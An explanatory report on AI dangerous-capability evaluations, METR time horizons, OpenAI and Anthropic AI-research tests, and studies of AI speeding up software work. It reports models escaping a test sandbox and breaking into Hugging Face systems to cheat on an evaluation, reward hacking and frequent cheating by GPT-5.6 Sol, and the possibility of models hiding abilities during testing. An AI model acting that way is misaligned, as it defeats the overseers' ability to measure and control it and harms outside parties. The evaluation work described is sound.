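# Capability evaluations for AI research, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and persuasion: what is measured and what remains unknown

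## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what can its result show?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would make severe harm easier to cause. These tests usually cover help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, manipulation of people, and AI research done by a model on its own. Developers test their own models, mostly before release. Independent groups and government bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also run tests.

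Dangerous-capability evaluation is only a few years old. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring how models tend to behave, credits the idea of "dangerous capabilities" to 2023 work by Shevlane and colleagues. Also in 2023, staff from another AI-safety nonprofit founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley group that tests leading models and publishes the results. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR is funded mainly by private philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies.

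Developers meanwhile began to publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which the developer says it will need stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* surveys practice among the developers who belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The tests it describes are mainly used to find out whether a new model has reached a threshold.

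### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model's capability is what it can do at full effort, with good tools and instructions. Its propensity is what it tends to do without being specifically asked, such as breaking a rule to finish a task. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to restrict users' access to a capability, such as training the model to refuse, blocking certain answers with filters, and monitoring accounts.

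If a model that can write working attack code obeys every user, a criminal can use it, even though the model has no bad tendencies of its own. If it refuses nearly everyone, someone who steals the model or gets past the refusals can still use that ability. Carter Musheno makes a similar point in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (departing from what its developers and users intended), or the reverse.

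*FUSE* (2026), a proposal for testing all of this together, lists the predictable errors people make when they read one kind of score as if it were another. A test of hazardous knowledge overstates the risk if the model would refuse to share that knowledge. A refusal rate understates the risk if the few answers the model does give are usable. A rating of how harmful the answers are covers only the answers the model gave. Propensity also needs to be measured separately, because *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* found that between systems of similar ability, differences in traits such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in performance.

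### Four kinds of evidence

Question-and-answer tests provide the least direct evidence of real harm. The model answers a fixed set of questions on, say, virology, and a program marks the answers. To infer danger from a high score, one has to assume that a lack of knowledge was holding attackers back and that a model that can pass the test can also guide someone through the work. Neither assumption is obviously true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that strong reasoning scores do not establish reliable planning, tool use or execution, but also that several moderate abilities may be enough when someone combines them in a suitable workflow.

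Agentic tasks come closer to real use because the model acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, for example to break into a practice computer or to write and debug a program. Applying the results to the real world assumes that the practice environment resembles the real one, but it is usually tidier. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rated METR's tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they improved over time at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and performance in the world.

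Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people perform a task, which is what matters for misuse. Researchers give one group access to the model and a control group only the internet or some other stated alternative, then compare how well each does. Applying the results to real misuse still requires assuming that the volunteers resemble real attackers in skill and persistence and that the task resembles the real one. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that organisers who supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal remove some of the obstacles that a malicious person would face.

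Observed incidents are another source of evidence. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. By the company's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, they exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. An incident like this shows that an ability works outside a simulation, but how far the case generalises still has to be inferred. The outcome also depends on the model's propensities and on failed safeguards, as well as on its ability. Incidents have no control group, so when a human attacker has used a model, analysts still have to work out what the attacker would have managed without it. A lack of incidents is weak evidence that models lack an ability, since perhaps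 nobody competent has tried to use them that way.

### How evaluators build a test

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm and by what steps. Musheno describes a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and a ladder of expertise, money, materials and access that the actor climbs to reach it. A state starts with most of these resources and a novice with very few. A model may provide some of what is missing, such as an explanation of uranium enrichment, but not the centrifuges. The evaluator looks for the step that currently stops the actor and that a model might supply. For a novice who wants a biological weapon, experts may decide that this step is hands-on laboratory skill.

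Testing the harmful act would often be illegal or unsafe, so evaluators use a proxy task that requires similar skills but uses harmless materials or runs inside a sealed-off network. They also need a human baseline, which is the score or time of people with stated expertise on the same task, because a score of 60% on its own could be alarming or trivial. Collecting baselines takes a lot of work. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and still had to estimate the human time for 21 tasks. Baselines also depend on who is tested. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

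The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes extra training. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff do this. They first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its loop of actions) and fix spurious failures. They then run the larger test set. How much effort is enough depends on the threat model, and the Frontier Model Forum advises matching what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve.

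Where they can, evaluators test a safeguards-off model, a version without refusals or blocking filters, because otherwise a refusal could be mistaken for inability. The Forum argues that even people with few resources can get past ordinary safety training through jailbreaks (prompts that defeat refusals) or light retraining, so evaluations should measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

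Models do not give the same output every time, so one attempt per task is not enough. METR runs each task six times, or roughly 1,000 runs for a full evaluation. A program scores each run, and staff then review the runs that look like reward hacks, in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The tests also contain mistakes. When METR (2026) revised its suite, it changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy hacks, and raised the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These revisions changed the estimates for the models. Automatic scoring also tends to overstate performance. METR reports that performance drops substantially when the assessment covers the quality of the whole result.

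### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the stated alternative. Researchers report it as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio of success rates, which can give very different impressions. The two invented trials below each have 100 people per group.

| Invented trial | Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Difference | Ratio |
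|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| Easier task | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

On the hard task, it is accurate to say either that the model triples success or that it helps only 4 people in 100. The model's effect is larger on the hard task when measured by ratio, but larger on the easier task when measured by difference. The difference gives the number of extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts, while the ratio gives the factor by which the model multiplies the existing risk. A reader needs both underlying rates to calculate either measure, and the group sizes to judge whether the gap could be due to chance. With 2 successes against 6, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time.

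Some studies report an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. Odds are successes divided by failures. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), the odds ratio would imply that about 54% of the model group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate rather than 4.7.

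### How a time horizon works

For agentic tasks, METR condenses a model's results into a single number, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR takes the human time for each task as the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, and records how often the model succeeds. Kwa and colleagues then fit this curve:

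*p* = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

*p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure estimates *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

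The same equation gives the odds of success as (*h*/*t*) raised to the power β. If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the model's odds are 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The models in the 2025 paper similarly had 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work unattended. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task lengths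 are based on someone new to the project, like a freelance contractor, and the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The method also needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails. Once a model solves nearly all of them, the test approaches saturation and the upper end of the estimate becomes very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). These used far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable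 Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account.

Even well inside the range, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

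### What success and failure prove

If a model completes a task and the scoring is sound, it has the ability under the conditions of that test. The result sets a minimum for any estimate of what the model can do, though the ability may not carry over to a real target. A failure does not show that the model lacks the ability, because it might succeed in a different set-up.

A model can be capable of far more than an evaluation shows. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

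Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities. That seems logically right, but ruling out misuse only requires showing that likely attackers could not get the dangerous ability out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, if evaluators are better than attackers at eliciting abilities. Evaluators have an advantage because they can test models without safeguards and train them further, at least until somebody steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They doubt that current evaluation teams are good enough, especially against states. Showing that attackers could not elicit an ability also would not rule out harm from a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, because such a model might use abilities that no evaluator had found, or hide abilities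 during the test.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues with more than 100 contributors, similarly concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. This makes capability thresholds hard to apply, since a developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs to show that it falls below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to support that claim. A developer can show that the new model is weaker than an older one already judged safe, or that novices who use it still fall well short of experts on the step that matters. It can also leave a margin for better elicitation and set a date for retesting, because outsiders often find better techniques soon after a release.

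Some thresholds are red lines and others are early warnings. An early warning works only if a milder ability appears long enough before the dangerous one for people to act. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this. The gap may be shorter than the time between two rounds of testing, or a single advance in training may produce both abilities at once.

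## How much AI research can AI systems do on their own?

AI systems can now do much of the engineering in AI research, such as finding bugs, speeding up code and running experiments, when a person has set the goal. They are far worse at deciding which approach is worth pursuing and judging whether their results are any good. In mid-2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected what the agents wrote.

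Developers test for these abilities because a model that could do AI research by itself might help build its successor faster than people could check either model. Some of the tests are meant to give early warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes debugging as a possible early sign of growing research ability. Finding a bug often means searching through a lot of information, but it doesn't require new infrastructure.

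### What counts as AI research in a test

To improve a language model, a researcher chooses a question, writes code, makes it run fast on the available chips, trains models, tracks down whatever broke, and decides what the results mean. Nearly all current tests cover the steps between choosing the question and interpreting the results.

Most of these tests are based on a few earlier designs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of them. In MLE-bench, models enter 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model, and a program compares their results with the human leaderboards. RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering problems with time limits, so that AI agents can be compared with human experts. The best-known test of reproducing papers is OpenAI's PaperBench, in which a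 model has to rebuild the experiments of published papers from scratch. CORE-Bench is easier in one respect, because the agent starts with the published code and data.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI replaced its older tests when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, in July 2026. Models were nearing the top score on one old test, and another contained some problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. OpenAI ran the new set of five tests on GPT-6 Astra in September and on GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It plots most scores as curves across levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks while it works) rather than reporting single numbers.

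In **Internal Research Debugging**, the model gets the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause. The set contains 41 real bugs that originally took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which works out to 32 of the 41, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself improved on GPT-5.5, but still below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of reaching its "High" capability threshold for AI self-improvement.

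Most of these tasks begin after somebody has noticed that an experiment failed. Noticing the failure can be the hardest part of ordinary research, since a bug that makes a result look better than it is gives nobody a reason to look for it. In six tasks that come closer to this situation, the model has to rediscover misbehaviour by an AI system, or a faulty training environment, from real experiments without a hint about what to look for.

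**KernelGen 1P** tests whether a model can write a faster kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip. The model gets a development environment for OpenAI's own hardware, reference materials, and tests of speed and correctness. Its kernel must give the same output as the reference version in less time. Solutions that fake the speed measurement or move the calculation to a different processor don't count. OpenAI describes both Sol and Astra as performing strongly. A high score is evidence that a model can work with unfamiliar hardware, but not that it can choose which calculation is worth speeding up, because that is decided in advance.

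Anthropic has a related test in which its models speed up code that trains a language model. The company reports a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The size of any speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so these figures can't be compared directly with results on someone else's code.

**NanoGPT.** The model gets a program that trains a small language model, and one H100, a processor widely used for AI. It can change the training code and settings, and has to reach a set level of prediction accuracy as fast as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

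score = (*t*₀ − *t*) / *t*₀

Here *t*₀ is the training time of the supplied program and *t* is the training time after the model's changes. Any result slower than the original scores zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the supplied program. The scale compresses large gains, so going from 90% to 95% requires doubling the speed.

Sol improved substantially on GPT-5.5 in this test, and Astra did better than Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra then made what Zvi Mowshowitz calls a huge jump in his newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI cautions that the test uses a small training set-up. Success does not show that a model could design and operate the training of a frontier model, where a failed run costs far more and many choices can't be tested in advance.

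**PostTrainBench Lite** tests post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one. The model being tested gets a small open-source base model, one H100, internet access, datasets and five hours. It has to choose the training data and method, run the training, and use what it learns along the way to improve the base model on a particular benchmark. The 12 tasks combine three base models with four benchmarks, which include mathematics and programming.

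score = (*S* − *S*₀) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

*S* is the benchmark score of the newly trained model, *S*₀ that of the base model, and *S*₁ that of a reference version that has already had instruction training. If the base model gets 20 points and the reference version 70 (invented figures), a model that reaches 45 scores 0.5. Scores can't go below 0 or above 1, so a model that beats the reference still gets 1. Another language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and sets the score to zero if it finds any.

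Sol chose data and ran experiments better than GPT-5.5 within the five hours. But OpenAI reports that the models often rely on a narrow set of strategies and can't yet reliably carry out a full training plan across different base models and goals. They sometimes tuned the training too narrowly to the evaluation when using more reasoning effort, which lowered their results.

**MLE-Bench Revised** has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative Kaggle-style competitions from its 2024 test and replaced others with problems from 2025 and 2026. The model gets data, instructions and computing power, and has to train a system that makes accurate predictions on hidden examples. The model may check its performance on the hidden data up to three times along the way.

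The revised MLE-bench scores a model's solution by its percentile within a set of strong reference solutions, which OpenAI generates with software that uses extra computing power on each problem. Unlike the original, it therefore doesn't directly compare models with human competitors. OpenAI says the revised version is closer to saturation than the original but still gives more information.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra of 17 November 2026, as quoted by Mowshowitz, puts debugging and KernelGen in the "Initial Stage" and the other three tests in the "Secondary Stage". GPT-6.2 Astra was the first publicly released model that OpenAI rated High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz thinks the five tests don't give a great picture alone but are good enough combined with experience from use inside the company. He also asks for more curiosity about why some scores fell. OpenAI chose the target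 of each test before the model started, so even perfect scores wouldn't show whether the model could pick a worthwhile target.

### How the time horizon has grown

METR's time horizon depends on how long people take to do the same tasks. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post on the original study's paper, people failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. They earned bonuses for speed or success. The models had no time limit and a generous allowance of text for thinking and working.

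METR averaged the times from successful human attempts only. If slower people were more likely to give up or run out of time, this average underestimates how long a hard task would take a typical worker. Attempts were also limited to eight hours, so any longer task lengths had to be estimated.

In January 2026 METR moved to a revised set of tasks and new testing software, and recalculated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but some changed a lot. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same.

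| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

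The first four values come from METR's January table. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%.

The horizon has grown very fast by every estimate, but the rate depends on the period measured. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about seventeenfold growth per year. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth per year. These three rates lead to very different forecasts even a few years ahead. Some of the early growth may also overstate progress. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon crossed most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

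METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks to measure them. The January set has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Suppose all of them took exactly eight hours and success fell with length as in the earlier example, with β equal to 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon should then solve about 21 of them, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 25. A few scoring errors or lucky runs could hide this four-task difference. Shorter tasks don't help much, since the two models would solve 94% and 97% of the one-hour tasks.

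METR didn't regard its result for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement, because the model cheated unusually often, by exploiting flaws in the tests or breaking their rules. METR still judged from other evidence that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

According to Newsroom America, the human times are estimates for the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in their update of 20 November 2026. Estimates are hard to avoid when a task would take a skilled person weeks, but they make the measurement less certain in the range where the leading models now are. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts difficulty for AI systems, especially as test suites include more long tasks.

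### Does the horizon carry over to real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't reflect how AI performs in real work. He compares the chart, and forecasts that extend it, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He writes that real work in these companies is messier and that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter. The length of tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks tests favour neat tasks because a program has to be able to mark the answer.

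Naam's point about neat tasks is well supported, since METR's own staff found that models do worse on messier tasks. The slow growth inside OpenAI is harder to interpret, because staff choose which tasks to give to an AI system and may choose harder ones as the models improve. The success rate at a given task length could then stay flat while the models get better. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because he says the company hasn't released figures of the same quality. Still, his comparison undermines the assumption that a company could give an AI system with a 12-hour horizon any 12-hour job and expect it to succeed half the time.

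### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions that had no fixed metric to improve. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. An agent worked on each question. Researchers who had spent months on the same question for the original paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

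One question was about the personas that language models take on, and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it had before. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for computing. It could use the open web, pass work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues extended the original deadline from five days to six.

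The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them, which the team had to fix. Of the 11 coauthors who answered a question about their expectations before the experiment, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas.

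The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personas got a 2 and the one on changed data got a 1. Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found conclusions that the evidence did not support. In the paper on changed data, the agent tried a few possible signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such detector could exist.

Both agents settled on a direction too early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after 5. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline but never changed direction again. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check how much remained at any time.

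The AI reviewer built into the set-up never accepted a draft, and it warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, one of the expert reviewers, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. The agents were mostly honest about their failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers to make a result look better.

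A weak scaffold could have caused some of these mistakes, so the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one properly or writing the paper. It found and used real data that had changed over time, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it otherwise made many of the same mistakes.

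Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The team acknowledges that some of its leading members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards a weak negative result. Correcting these problems seems unlikely to raise a score of 1 or 2 to an acceptance, and the failures recurred with a second model. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the experiment can't show whether those newer models have the same weaknesses.

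### Why few tests measure research judgement

METR's November update has newer evidence. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar results on different tasks. The finding about evaluation design depends on the opinion of people who design evaluations for a living and presumably have high standards.

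Judgement takes a lot of work to test because an expert may need days to review one open-ended paper, whereas a program can time a training run thousands of times. Sending AI-written papers to ordinary peer review is easier, and a few have passed. One of three papers from the automated system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

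The same difficulty affects training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, has led to fast progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It's harder to reward a good choice of research direction when nobody will know for months whether it was good. An AI reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad might remove this obstacle. The reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues correctly rejected bad papers, but they saw no good ones, so it's unclear whether they could tell the difference or simply reject nearly everything.

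It's also unclear how much research judgement an AI system needs before it matters. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions rather than steady improvement on a well-defined measure. If most of it is steady improvement, the scored tests cover more of the relevant work than they seem to. People can also keep choosing the questions while AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic's staff described roughly this arrangement to METR, which examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they said that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

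## Does AI measurably speed up the development of AI?

AI systems could make AI research much faster even if people keep choosing the questions. The leading laboratories report that AI does a fast-growing share of their work, but it's much less clear how much faster their models improve as a result. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic maintains that its released models haven't reached the acceleration threshold in its safety framework.

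### Why a faster task need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 50 writing code and 50 running experiments and checking results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, it takes 5 days and the project takes 55. The whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would only go twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law:

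overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If that part becomes ten times faster, AI has to affect 56% of the original time to double the overall pace and 83% to quadruple it. In the example, the 50 days that AI didn't affect now make up 91% of the project, so further improvements in coding would hardly shorten it.

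The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same order. But researchers may start a second project while they wait, or try more ideas because code now takes less effort to write. They can then gain more than the formula implies, if the extra ideas are worth trying.

Computing power is one likely limit on how much AI can speed up its own development. An experiment that needs two weeks on the available chips takes two weeks however quickly the code was written. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power used for them fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), other models took up about 85% of the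 freed computing power, which suggests that researchers still had more experiments to run than chips to run them on.

People also have to check the code that AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and the company describes this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall speedup.

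### What the laboratories count

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2* reports that Anthropic put this share at 80% in mid-2026 and at more than 90% in November, under engineers' supervision. The company also reported that each engineer merged (added to the shared code) about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

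Neither AI's share of the code nor the number of lines measures the speed of research. An engineer who spends as long checking AI-written code as she would have spent writing it saves no time, even though AI's share is 100%. The number of lines can also rise because AI writes longer programs for the same job.

Anthropic's **R&D Automation Index** covers more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was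 at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A consistent bias in the ratings could distort the 26% figure but would not easily explain the rise from under 1% six months earlier. The harder problem is that the index measures who does the work, not how much sooner it gets done. If agents take on thousands of small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share may rise without saving anyone time.

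OpenAI says it reached its goal of building an **"automated research intern"** in September 2026, by its own measurements. The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

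The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. One short correction counts the same as constant steering, so this figure doesn't show how much human time these tasks still took.

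By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. This ratio measures effort, so a day an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as a day it spends solving the problem. Active experimenters also ran more experiments each, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The company thinks that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures.

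Anthropic has also tested research decisions by comparing Claude's proposed next step with what a human researcher did. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researcher in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The Decoder reports that the comparison used 129 cases in which the researcher had taken a detour. Choosing these cases favours the model, so the improvement over older models is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't show that the model generally has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

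### What happens when software developers use AI

Studies of ordinary software developers have better comparison groups than the laboratories' figures do. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI. Other randomised trials found that AI made developers 21% to 56% faster, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that those trials used isolated tasks. METR's trial tested tools from early 2025, so it's poor evidence about current ones.

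In a later survey, which METR reported in May 2026, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers estimated about 4 times for Mythos Preview. People are bad at judging how much AI raises their own productivity, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses one of Anthropic's risk reports, refers to earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

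He and colleagues instead used records from a mid-sized business software company, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Staff could use commercial AI tools without spending limits. The study counted merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

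A simple comparison between users and non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and continued to rise with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the new pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

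Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to review. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and more often approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality did not fall, though design problems can take longer than a few months to appear.

The result is strong evidence that AI can substantially increase how much code a real company produces. The size of the increase is less certain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Stricter controls for changes over time lowered the estimate from 2 times to 1.5 times. The gains were concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in old code. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case and its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. An AI laboratory might gain more, because its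 staff get the newest models first, or less, because its experiments need so much computing power.

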